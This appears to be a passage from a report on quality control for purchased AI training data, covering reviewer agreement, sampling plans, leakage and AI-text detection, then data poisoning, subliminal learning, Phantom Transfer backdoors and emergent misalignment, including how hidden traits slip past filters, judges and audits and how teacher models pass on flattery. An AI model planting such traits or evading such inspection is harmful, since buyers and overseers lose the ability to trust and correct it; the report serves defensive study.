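Suppose both reviewers flag the same two pairs out of 200, each flags three more that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 192. They agree on 97% of the pairs. That sounds excellent, but two people who each flagged 2.5% of the pairs at random would agree 95% of the time, because nearly every verdict is a pass. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

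Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the reviewers agreed and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this example $p_e = 0.025^2 + 0.975^2 = 0.951$, so kappa is only 0.38. The third lawyer therefore decides whether a $200,000 lot passes. The reviewers agreed on two defects and disagreed on six, so with a limit of three, the lot fails if the third lawyer upholds at least two of the six.

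A low kappa may mean that a reviewer is careless, that the rules are vague, or that the questions are hard. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which drew on labelling tasks from 14 published papers, offers some help in telling these apart. It found that labels varied more on ambiguous texts. Agreement between human coders fell on the less reliable tasks, and so did agreement between models and human coders. Crowd workers agreed less with the coders on every kind of task. So the buyer should rewrite the rules if disputes cluster on a few kinds of question, and replace a reviewer who disagrees with everyone.

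A high kappa doesn't prove that the verdicts are right. Klie and colleagues point out that well-known datasets contain a fair number of errors despite high agreement. For example, two lawyers who learned the same outdated rule will both accept a wrong notice period.

To test whether reviewers can judge correctness, the buyer plants pairs whose faults it already knows and counts how many the reviewers catch. Easy planted items show only whether a reviewer is paying attention. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) hid three checks in every 30 posts and discarded the work of anyone who failed two, but each check told the participant which label to choose. A reviewer could pass checks like these without knowing any employment law. A better planted item is an otherwise correct answer in which the buyer has changed the notice period from four weeks to two.

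If the reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their chance of recognising an error of that kind is roughly 80%, though with so few items the true figure could be from about 56% to 94%. The buyer can narrow this range by pooling results over several lots.

Language models can also review the data, and they are cheap enough to read all of it. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, 25,000 labels from a GPT model cost $29. Three of the four classifiers trained on those labels beat the same classifiers trained on a human-labelled set costing $316. But classifiers trained on the models' labels made more of their mistakes with high confidence. A buyer that sends only low-confidence cases to a lawyer would miss those mistakes.

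Which labels count as errors also depends on the model checking them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) audited 8,552 test pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. One model confirmed 191 labelling errors, at least two of the three judge models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38. Some of this variation is probably a matter of taste, as it would be among people, but a vendor could fairly object to a rejection that depended on the buyer's choice of model.

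*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), which used models to point human reviewers to likely errors in two logic datasets, advises testing the model on a small set of known cases to confirm that it rarely flags correct items. It makes sense to have a model read all 5,000 pairs in a lot and have lawyers read the pairs it flags, plus the random sample. The two sets of results have to stay separate. The flagged pairs help find errors, but they overstate the lot's error rate because the model selected them for looking wrong.

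### Checks on every row

Some defects need no sampling because software can check every row for them. Matching hashes reveal exact duplicates. To find near-duplicates, a program breaks each text into overlapping runs of a few words and calculates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs two texts share divided by the number of distinct runs across both. A common threshold is 0.8. The full dataset contains 1.25 billion possible pairs, so programs use MinHash, a shortcut that compares short fingerprints of the texts. The buyer should check each lot against all earlier ones, since a vendor that resold 500 answers from lot 2 in lot 7 would collect another $20,000 for the same work.

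Benchmark leakage is another kind of duplication. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for comparing models, and a model trained on those questions will look better than it is. The usual defence is to search the training data for text it shares with the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a search for matching runs of eight words or word fragments in the training data of a family of open models. It reports that the highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in the reasoning examples for fine-tuning. At that rate, 13 of the 50,000 legal answers would match.

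A search of this kind misses paraphrases and translations. For its Nemotron 3.5 models, Nvidia shortlisted suspicious examples and had another model judge them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that this removed about 0.09% of the examples used after initial training. The removed examples matched 6% of the benchmark questions.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence against string matching in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, for examples that set the same task as a benchmark question in different words. When they ran the standard filters on the matches they had confirmed, none removed more than 6.5% of them. They also found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, word for word in one of the fine-tuning datasets, although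 Olmo's developers had filtered their data. The developers have since fixed this.

Leaking just four reworded test questions per 10,000 examples raised scores on other questions from the same reasoning benchmark by 10 to 11 percentage points. That rate would put 20 leaked pairs in the invented purchase, and a random sample of 200 would have only an 8% chance of including any of them. The buyer should therefore search all the data, and should run the search itself because a vendor given the buyer's private test questions could leak them.

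Machine-written text has become much easier to detect. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut et al., 2026) tested general-purpose models and a commercial detector, Pangram 4.1, on more than 36,000 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. At Gemini's rate, a buyer would wrongly flag about three of 25,000 answers that lawyers had written themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was similarly accurate, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, so a buyer could check every document in a purchase of 50,000 for about $1,350.

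This helps when a lawyer retypes a chatbot's answer, because the wording is still the machine's. It helps less when the lawyer rewords the answer. Desai and colleagues also asked the models who had supplied a text's ideas. When people had retold a machine's story in their own words, Claude Fable 5.2 identified the source of the ideas 98% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon only 30%. Legal answers may be harder to attribute than stories, because two competent lawyers will often make the same points.

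The detectors are weaker on text that a person planned and a machine wrote or polished. On a smaller sample, the best general-purpose models identified such text as machine-written about 77% to 81% of the time. Part of the problem is defining what counts as machine-written, since some of these texts differed from the human original in only 2% of their words. The contract should therefore specify the detector, its version, the threshold and the treatment of "mixed" results. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very few false alarms from two commercial detectors on essays written before ChatGPT. But the false-alarm rate for one of them, GPTZero, rose about tenfold when the researchers relaxed the threshold and counted mixed results as AI use.

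Language affects a detector's accuracy even more. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one freely available detector flagged 81.4% of human-written passages in Kazakh as AI-generated. Buyers of data in a less common language should first test the detector on text they know people wrote.

Requiring two detectors to agree before treating a text as machine-written can protect honest writers. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested two detectors on 1.77 million English web pages from before 2022, when any flag was almost certainly false. Both detectors flagged 5,278 pages, or 0.3%, close to the number expected if their mistakes were unrelated. If the two had equal error rates, each alone would have flagged about 5.5%. But they often caught the same machine-written text, so a second detector finds fewer extra cases than a buyer might hope.

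A flag is a reason to check the worker's log, which may settle whether the worker used a language model. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), a study of survey respondents, found that copying or pasting large amounts of text was a highly effective sign of language model use.

### How many defects to allow

If a fraction $p$ of a large lot is defective, and the buyer reads $n$ pairs and accepts the lot when it finds no more than $c$ defects, the lot passes with probability

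$$P(\text{accept}) = \sum_{k=0}^{c} \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance of drawing exactly $k$ defective pairs. The formula assumes that the reviewers recognise every defect. The buyer draws without replacement, so the hypergeometric distribution is strictly the correct one, but for 200 pairs out of 5,000 the difference is tiny. The table compares two plans.

| Defects in the lot | Read 200, allow up to 3 | Read 90, allow none |
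|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 98% pass | 64% pass |
| 1% | 86% | 40% |
| 2% | 43% | 16% |
| 3% | 15% | 6% |
| 5% | 1% | 1% |

Both plans reject nearly every lot with 5% defects, and the second requires less than half as much reading. However, the second also rejects 60% of lots with 1% defects, half the rate the contract allows. A vendor that understood this would refuse the second plan or charge more.

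Under the first plan, a lot with exactly 2% defects fails more often than not, even though it is within the limit the vendor promised, and a lot with 3% defects, which exceeds that limit, passes about one time in seven. Over ten lots, a vendor that always delivers 1% defects has only a 22% chance of passing every test. The parties should expect an occasional unlucky rejection and agree in advance how to handle it.

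To choose a plan properly, the parties agree on a defect rate that should nearly always pass, a higher one that should nearly always fail, and how often they can tolerate a mistake in each direction. Suppose lots with 1% defects should pass at least 95% of the time, and lots with 3% defects at most 10% of the time. The smallest single sample that achieves this is about 390 pairs, with up to seven defects allowed. Having two reviewers check the sample would cost $26,000 per lot, or 13% of the lot's price. Distinguishing a 1% defect rate from a 2% rate would take a much larger sample.

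In sequential sampling, reviewers check examples in random order and stop as soon as the lot is plainly good or plainly bad, which usually means checking fewer examples. Klie and colleagues simulated this on 24,799 film reviews with known labelling errors. Under the looser of their two settings, a fixed sample required 305 film reviews, while the best sequential plan required an average of 155. The saving shrinks when the true error rate lies between the two rates the parties have named.

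Reviewers who miss defects make all of these plans more likely to accept a lot. If they recognise 80% of defects, a lot with a 2% defect rate appears to have a rate of 1.6%, and the first plan passes it 60% of the time instead of 43%. The buyer can measure the reviewers' detection rate by planting items with known defects, then lower the limit to compensate.

The share of accepted lots that are bad depends on how many bad lots the vendor supplies, as well as on how often bad lots pass. If nine out of ten of a vendor's lots have 3% defects and the tenth has 1%, about 61% of the lots that pass will have 3% defects, even though only 15% of such lots pass. The test is therefore most trustworthy when the vendor is already fairly good.

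Instead of doing the calculations, the parties can adopt tables that manufacturers have published for this purpose since the last century. The best-known is ISO 2859-1, whose third edition, *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), appeared in January 2026. The buyer picks an acceptance quality limit, or AQL, which ISO defines as the highest acceptable average percentage of defective items. Because the limit applies to the average, a single lot somewhat worse than the limit may well pass. Protection comes partly from switching rules, which tighten inspection when quality falls and relax it when quality stays high. The new edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots from a producer that has qualified.

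ISO intends the scheme for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one process. The lawyers and the machine-drafting subcontractor would need separate series, and ten lots may be too few for the switching rules to have much effect. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (ISO 2859-2, 2020) better suits short series and one-off purchases, such as a closed company's emails. The buyer names a quality level it would be unhappy to receive, and the plans usually keep the chance of accepting such a lot below 10%.

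ISO's *Combined accept-zero sampling systems and process control procedures for product acceptance* (2017), which ISO reviewed and confirmed in 2024, covers plans that allow no defects in the sample. It treats sampling as second best to process control. Ideally, the supplier controls its process well enough that the customer needs little or no inspection, and sampling verifies that the controls work. For training data, this supports spending money on worker screening and work logs before larger samples. A zero-defect rule suits critical defects best, since one stolen document is reason enough to stop and investigate.

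### An official precedent from China

China's national standard for public AI services, GB/T 45654-2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It requires developers to check a random sample before collecting data from a source, which can be a commercial supplier. If more than 5% contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not collect the data. The developer must check again after collection, with the same limit.

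Under the standard, a developer may use commercial data only if the supplier can provide commitments about its source, quality and safety, with supporting evidence. The developer must also review what the supplier provides, as under the companion standard on fine-tuning data. These requirements set a compulsory minimum of warranties and due diligence for developers that follow the standard.

People must also sample every batch of annotations that teach a model ordinary tasks. The annotators redo the batch if the sample contains inaccurate content, and the developer discards the batch if the sample contains prohibited content. Every annotation meant to make the model's answers safer needs approval from at least one reviewer.

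The list of prohibited content includes discrimination, stolen trade secrets and violations of privacy, which buyers elsewhere want to avoid too. It also includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system and harming the national image, so a dataset could fail for containing political criticism that is lawful in most democracies. A foreign buyer has no reason to copy these political prohibitions, but the sampling method would work equally well with another definition of a defect.

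Under Appendix B of the standard, which is for reference, assessors read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of each data type, such as text or images, by hand, and at least 96% must be free of the listed risks. They also run keyword searches or classifiers on at least 10% of the data, and 98% of that sample must pass.

The manual check is precise enough that data with 5% bad items passes about 0.2% of the time, while data with 3.5% bad items passes about 96% of the time. But the sample is drawn from all the text combined, so if one vendor supplied 50,000 of a developer's 50 million texts, the sample will contain about four of that vendor's examples. The standard's separate 5% limit for each source could solve this problem, but the standard gives no sample size for it.

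The rule for annotation batches has the same weakness. Read literally, it is a zero-defect plan with no minimum sample size. A developer could comply by reading ten items or 200, but a batch with 2% errors would pass 82% of the time in the first case and 2% of the time in the second.

The higher pass rate for software has a plausible explanation. If 4% of the data is bad and the software recognises only half of the bad data, the measured pass rate will be 98%. The two limits are therefore consistent if the software catches half as much bad data as a careful reader. Reading a fixed 10% is harder to defend. IPPC shows that the protection from a fixed percentage varies widely with lot size. A 2% sample has a 19% chance of detecting a 10% infestation in a lot of 100 items, and a 99.8% chance in a lot of 3,000.

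### Finding a few bad examples

A percentage is a suitable measure for ordinary errors, such as wrong notice periods, because a model can tolerate some of them. But a handful of poisoned examples or stolen documents may do serious harm, so for these the buyer wants to know the chance that the sample will include at least one.

Suppose $D$ of the $N$ examples are bad and the buyer reads $n$ at random. Each bad example escapes the sample with probability $1 - n/N$, so the chance that all of them escape is

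$$P(\text{none drawn}) = \binom{N-D}{n} \Big/ \binom{N}{n} \approx \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^{D}$$

Setting this to 5% gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one:

$$n \approx N\left(1 - 0.05^{1/D}\right)$$

For the 50,000 legal answers, with one reviewer at five minutes a pair, the results are as follows.

| Bad examples | Pairs to read | Cost of reading |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 595 | $20,000 |
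| 10 | 12,900 | $430,000 |
| 1 | 47,500 | $1.6 million |

The buyer's routine tests already involve reading 200 pairs from each of ten lots, or 2,000 in all. If 250 bad examples are scattered through the purchase, that sample will almost certainly include at least one. If there are only ten, the chance is 34%.

A clean sample can leave more defects undetected than people tend to think. If the reviewers find no defects in $n$ pairs, the highest defect rate $p$ compatible with that result at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the reviewers find no defects in 1,000 pairs, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 150 bad examples in the purchase.

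All of this assumes that a reviewer who draws a bad example recognises it. IPPC warns inspectors not to assume so in general, because some infections show no symptoms and people make mistakes. Its own training material, IPPC's *A Practical Manual of Methodologies for Sampling of Consignments*, nevertheless sets the detection rate at 100% in its worked answers. If a reviewer recognises a bad example with probability $s$, then

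$$P(\text{found}) \approx 1 - \left(1 - \frac{sD}{N}\right)^{n}$$

With 250 bad examples and a sample of 595, the chance of finding at least one is 91% if $s$ is 80%, and 77% if $s$ is 50%. If $s$ is 1%, which may be too high for a backdoor whose trigger is an ordinary phrase, the chance is about 3%.

A larger sample then helps little. One reviewer who read all 50,000 pairs would have a 92% chance of spotting at least one of the 250 bad examples, but only a 1% chance if there were just one. Even the 92% is too high, because it assumes that missing one bad example doesn't make the reviewer more likely to miss the others. A lawyer who doesn't notice the trigger phrase in one answer will probably miss it in the other 249 for the same reason, and so will the second reviewer. Planted items can't reveal the problem either unless the buyer already knows what the trigger looks like. If the content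 gives a reader nothing to recognise, $s$ is zero, and so is the chance of finding a bad example at any sample size.

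## Hidden signals that data inspection misses

An attacker can use data that looks normal to plant a behaviour in the buyer's model. An honest vendor can also unknowingly deliver data that passes on a behaviour through subliminal learning.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud, Le and colleagues described this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every reply that contained anything except correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student, a copy of the same model that had never seen the instruction about owls, still developed a preference for them.

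In a later replication, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on datasets of 10,000 number lists each. Before training, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers to questions about its favourite animal. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in up to 50.4% of answers with its default system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a user's message. The figure reached 97.9% when the system prompt in both training and testing identified the model as ChatGPT. The same method had no effect for dolphins.

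The effect also occurs with computer code and written-out reasoning, and a teacher can pass on a preference it acquired through fine-tuning as well as one it was given by instruction. Inspecting the data doesn't reveal the trait. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) gave a language model examples from such datasets and had it guess the teacher's instruction, refining its guesses over many rounds. The model didn't name the animal in any of 20 runs.

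Number lists reliably pass on the trait only when the teacher and student share a base model, the original model both were built from. When researchers trained Qwen on numbers from GPT-4o, the effect almost disappeared. This limits the danger, but the models can easily match by accident. In the hypothetical purchase, if the developer builds the legal assistant on an open model, the subcontractor may well have drafted the dataset's answers with the same model because it was cheap to run.

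The student may also pick up a slightly different trait from the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured how much training raised the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers. In 75.3% of 900 evaluations, some other answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". A buyer who knows that a teacher tends to flatter people should therefore also test the student for related habits, such as reluctance to correct a mistake.

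### The dispute over the cause

Nobody disputes that the effect occurs, but researchers disagree about why, and about how often it would occur in ordinary fine-tuning. Nief and colleagues attribute it to LoRA, a cheap method that leaves the model's original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, the new matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. The number $r$ is the rank. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, rank 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

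In the wolf experiment with the default system prompt, the student mentioned wolves 20.8% of the time at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. The rank-32 student's rate also fell to 12.9% when they tested it without the system prompt it had seen in training. They conclude that subliminal learning is too fragile to be a dependable way of passing on behaviour.

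Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a mechanism. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, a steering vector, to the activations can push the model towards a trait. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that the teacher's instruction made:

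$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[h(s_{\text{trait}}, x) - h(s_{\text{neutral}}, x)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations, $x$ is a request for numbers, and $s$ is the system prompt, with or without the trait. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the data eliminated nearly all of the effect. Reversing the corresponding change in a trained student removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour.

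The owl vector also nudges the model towards certain numbers, which differ between models. Learning its own owl vector therefore doesn't help a different model predict the data, which would explain why the trait rarely crosses between models. The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Four of the animals tested on Qwen (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs) had vectors that couldn't change the model's stated preference, and none of the four passed to a student.

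Blank and colleagues partly agree with the LoRA explanation, since they too saw the trait pass only under low-rank training. But two later results suggest that "artifact" is too strong a word. Hu and colleagues trained only the table that converts words into numbers, without LoRA, and the effect became stronger. It also appeared in Llama 3 models that had barely responded to the usual method. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) saw a trait pass when they trained all the weights of a small Gemma model, although in most runs it had vanished by the end.

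So a buyer who trains all the weights is probably safer from this form of the effect, but can't rely on the choice of method as a safeguard, because a dataset that previously had no effect may have one when the training settings change. The effect is also sensitive to system prompts, so a tester who uses a different prompt from the one in training may miss a trait that customers later see.

### Phantom Transfer

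In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested data closer to a commercial dataset than number lists are, using about 52,000 everyday requests with short answers. The answers came from a teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers removed every answer that seemed to refer to the preferred subject. One remaining row in the UK dataset is a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, with the answer "59°".

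These preferences transferred between model families. Data from Google's Gemma 3 changed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the open model OLMo 2. In a smaller test with 20,000 examples, Qwen3-14B gave Reagan as the favourite president 96% of the time and Llama 3.1 74% of the time, compared with 0% for copies trained on clean data. But the strength of the effect was hard to predict. The newer Gemma 4 gave Reagan only 6% of the time, and in a test of 30 public figures, data favouring Neil Armstrong worked well on the largest student model while data favouring Pablo Picasso had no effect.

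The researchers tried 11 defences on the data, including a control that deleted a random 10% of the rows. The others included searches for unusual word frequencies, a language model that judged each row, four statistical methods for finding outliers, and a rewrite of every answer by another model. Some defences used information that no buyer would have. One version of the judge was told the favourite and how the attack worked, and one word-frequency filter compared the data with a clean version of the same dataset.

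None of the word filters or judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned rows, which is about as often as they flagged clean ones (3.6% for the ordinary word filter and 7.8% for the ordinary judge). Yet that filter and judge both caught 100% of the poisoned rows in a conventional backdoor dataset, where the trigger was a strange made-up word. A vendor could truthfully advertise that a filter has a perfect record against known attacks, even though it would be almost useless against this one.

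This table shows how often two students trained on the Gemma data named the favourite after various defences, averaged over the four favourites.

| Defence | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% of rows at random | 57% | 60% |
| Word filter with a clean version to compare | 60% | 61% |
| Judge that knows the attack | 52% | 50% |
| Rewrite every answer | 39% | 33% |

Rewriting helped most but did not work reliably. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the Reagan rate from 78% to 24%, but the UK rate rose from 36% to 52%. The researchers even trained a classifier on poisoned rows from the same four datasets. It sorted rows into five groups with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing, and stopped only the Stalin attack.

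Audits of the trained models did somewhat better. Petri, an automated tool in which one AI model questions another, gave the poisoned models scores close to those of an untouched one. But when the researchers asked the models simple questions, such as where their loyalty lay, a judge detected a problem in every evaluation of the Reagan models, compared with 30% of those of an untouched Gemma. The judge had more trouble identifying the problem, mentioning Reagan in 40% of the evaluations of GPT-4.1 and none of those of GPT-4.1 Mini.

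The researchers also built a backdoor that made the model favour Catholicism when Reagan was mentioned. Direct questions then raised suspicion in 20% of evaluations of GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 Mini and none for OLMo 2, compared with 10% for the untouched model. For Gemma 3, the figure was 80%. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report on tampering with AI systems, consider political bias fairly easy to detect in ordinary evaluations. These results suggest that detection depends on which questions the evaluator asks, and that a trigger can keep even good questions from revealing the bias.

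Unless they state otherwise, Draganov and colleagues poisoned every row of their datasets; for the backdoor, they poisoned half. They studied only fine-tuning on example answers, and they kept the answers short, which helped to hide the preference. Longer legal answers would give a teacher model more room to pass on a signal, but also more chances for the preference to show. The researchers judged the rows innocuous but ran no formal test with human reviewers, so a skilled editor might detect more than the filters did. I doubt, though, that anyone could detect much in an answer such as "59°".

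The cause is also unclear. The researchers suggest that different models learn similar associations between wording and subjects during their original training, which would explain why the preference transfers between model families. They tried to reproduce the effect with steering vectors and mostly failed, even though the preference was explicit in the steered teacher's text. Steering vectors may therefore explain the number lists but not this attack.

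### Share, number and dilution

Whether many good rows dilute the effect of a few bad ones depends on the kind of attack. Draganov and colleagues found that the poisoned share of the data determined the effect. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean rows was as potent as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, since both were 40% poisoned.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of poisoned samples needed to plant a backdoor barely changes as the dataset grows. They trained models of up to 13 billion parameters from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in all of them, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase was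 present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples this took.

The trigger probably explains much of the disagreement. Clean rows without the trigger don't contradict a rule about what to do when it appears. Most of the Phantom Transfer tests had no trigger, so every clean row weakened the general preference that the poisoned rows taught. A reviewer would recognise the openly harmful answers in the Llama test's fine-tuning examples, but might never draw one in a sample. Phantom Transfer needs many more rows, but a reviewer could read all of them without detecting the attack.

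Clarke and colleagues found a case in which adding clean data made a hidden behavior appear. Their teacher model wrote number lists under an instruction to answer only in German, and each request included the name Michael. A student model trained on 5,000 of these poisoned lists never answered in German. After the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, whose requests included other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time if a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and disappeared when all of them were.

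Their explanation is that the poisoned data always combines the task with the name, so the student can't tell which of them goes with German. Clean lists show the task without German, which leaves the name. They put this into a simple formula for the share of the trait that the student shows:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the clean task is to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to linking the trait with the task and with the trigger, respectively. With the illustrative values $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises this to 76%, while adding unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. The formula is only a rough guide. For example, it doesn't explain why enough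 poisoned examples sometimes worked alone.

| Experiment | What a reader would see in the bad rows | Effect of adding clean rows |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Harmful answers after a trigger phrase | Little change |
| Draganov and colleagues | Ordinary short answers | Weaker preference |
| Clarke and colleagues, German | Lists of numbers | A backdoor appears |

The hypothetical purchase would be prone to this last effect because all ten lots contain the same kind of question and answer. If one lot had a hidden signal and a distinctive feature in its prompts, the other nine would provide the contrast needed for a backdoor. A buyer could test that lot alone, find nothing wrong, and then create the backdoor by combining it with good data. The experiments used small models and data the researchers built for the purpose, so the risk for a large commercial model is uncertain.

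### Narrow data with broad effects

Sometimes a buyer can see what a dataset contains but not how it will affect the model. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that a model acquires from training on a narrow kind of bad example. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025 after models they had trained to write insecure code behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. Clarke and colleagues saw something similar with risky financial advice, which made a student model misaligned on every kind of prompt they tried.

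A competent reviewer could reject insecure code or reckless advice as bad work, but other training examples are less obviously wrong. Some models fine-tuned on the names of American birds from an 1838 book began to answer unrelated questions as if it were the 19th century. A reviewer might mark "Swallow-tailed Hawk" as outdated, a minor defect, but would have no reason to expect such names to change how a model answers questions that have nothing to do with birds.

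The same problem could arise in the legal answers. If a subcontractor's reviewers favoured answers that helped employers get around the rules, each answer might be defensible, but the model might still learn to help people get around rules in general. This is a guess, but researchers can now find such side effects without much effort. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) describes 6,575 datasets that have them. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

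Filters are more likely to work here than against Phantom Transfer. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, a word-frequency filter caught every bad row in a dataset that gave models the persona of Hitler, but none in another about Israeli dishes. A judge told what to look for caught every bad row in both, but a buyer seldom knows what to look for.

### Planted and inherited traits

An attacker who poisons data chooses the behaviour they want the model to learn, and perhaps a trigger for it, and has a reason to avoid detection. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model less capable, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than attacks through public web pages. Controls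 on who can write and edit the data help against such attackers.

Those controls don't prevent a student model from inheriting a trait from its teacher. Suppose the second subcontractor honestly uses a model that tends to flatter its users. It gives the model a sensible instruction, records everything and delivers accurate legal answers. A student trained on those answers could still become more inclined to flatter, particularly if it shares a base model with the teacher. An investigation would find no wrongdoing.

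A model can also pass on a trait by choosing data that other people or models wrote. Hu and colleagues used a small model to score 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers by how well they fitted an instruction to flatter or to cause harm. They trained five models on the 25,000 best-fitting pairs. All five moved towards the trait, including four unrelated to the model that did the scoring. A vendor that uses a model to pick its "best" examples could accidentally introduce a milder version of this problem, even if people wrote every word.

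None of these experiments measured how often commercial datasets carry hidden traits. Hu and colleagues studied only data built to carry them, though they mention early evidence of similar effects elsewhere. Inheritance seems the more likely problem for an ordinary buyer, since it needs no attacker and much purchased text now comes from models. Deliberate poisoning is probably rarer but could do more damage.

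### How the purchasing tools fare

The warranties in the flattery example could all be true. The vendor has the right to sell the data, has listed the teacher in Schedule 2 and has altered nothing to cause undisclosed behaviour, and at least 98% of the answers are legally correct. The buyer then has no breach to claim for, so the warranty is worth even less than the $100 calculated earlier for a hidden defect. If someone poisoned the data, the warranty against tampering is false, but the buyer still has to prove the tampering.

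Provenance records are more useful, provided they are complete. In one experiment, a 24-word system prompt gave a teacher model a preference for cats. If the subcontractor records the model's name and the question but leaves out the system prompt, the record lacks the most important fact. Even a complete record won't reveal a trait that the teacher acquired in its own training.

An auditor visiting the subcontractor would see reviewers correcting sensible answers and a system that logs every edit. The planted instruction might be one line in a settings file. The auditor could find it by asking for the full text of a few requests, but not by checking only staff, access and paperwork. In the flattery example, the auditor would find nothing on the premises because the cause is inside a model that another company trained.

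Acceptance sampling fails here because good and bad rows look alike, so the detection formula gives a zero chance of finding a bad row at any sample size. A tighter limit on defects only makes the vendor correct more visible errors, such as wrong notice periods. AI-text detectors are useful, however, because a flag on text sold as human work is a sign that there may be a teacher model the buyer hasn't identified.

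### What still helps

The most useful thing for a buyer to know is which model generated the data. If this teacher shares a base model with the student, the model being fine-tuned, the buyer can ask for data from a teacher with a different base. That should remove most of the risk seen with number lists, but it won't stop something like Phantom Transfer. The buyer can also ask the teacher a few hundred questions to see whether it flatters people or favours its maker's products, which are the traits to look for first in the student.

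The buyer should also check the recorded instructions, including the system prompt, against the provider's bill. If the recorded instructions and question total about 320 tokens per request, 25,000 requests should use about 8 million. If the provider charged for 9 million, about 40 tokens per request are unexplained, which is enough for an instruction to love cats. Retries could also explain the difference, so the buyer would need the log of individual requests to settle it. This check doesn't work if the subcontractor runs an open model on its own computers.

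Examining a whole dataset at once can reveal what reading row by row cannot. Hu and colleagues start from the fact that data written under an instruction is, on average, most predictable to the same model under that instruction. If $s^*$ is the teacher's real instruction and $s$ is a guess, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(s) = \mathcal{L}(s^*) + \mathbb{E}_x\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, s^*)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, s)\big)$$

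The last term measures how far the model's answers under the guess differ from its answers under the real instruction. It is never negative, so no guess can do better than the real instruction. The SALVE method first finds a string of numerical inputs that makes the data as predictable as possible. It then has the model put that string into words, one sentence at a time, and keeps the sentences that predict the data best.

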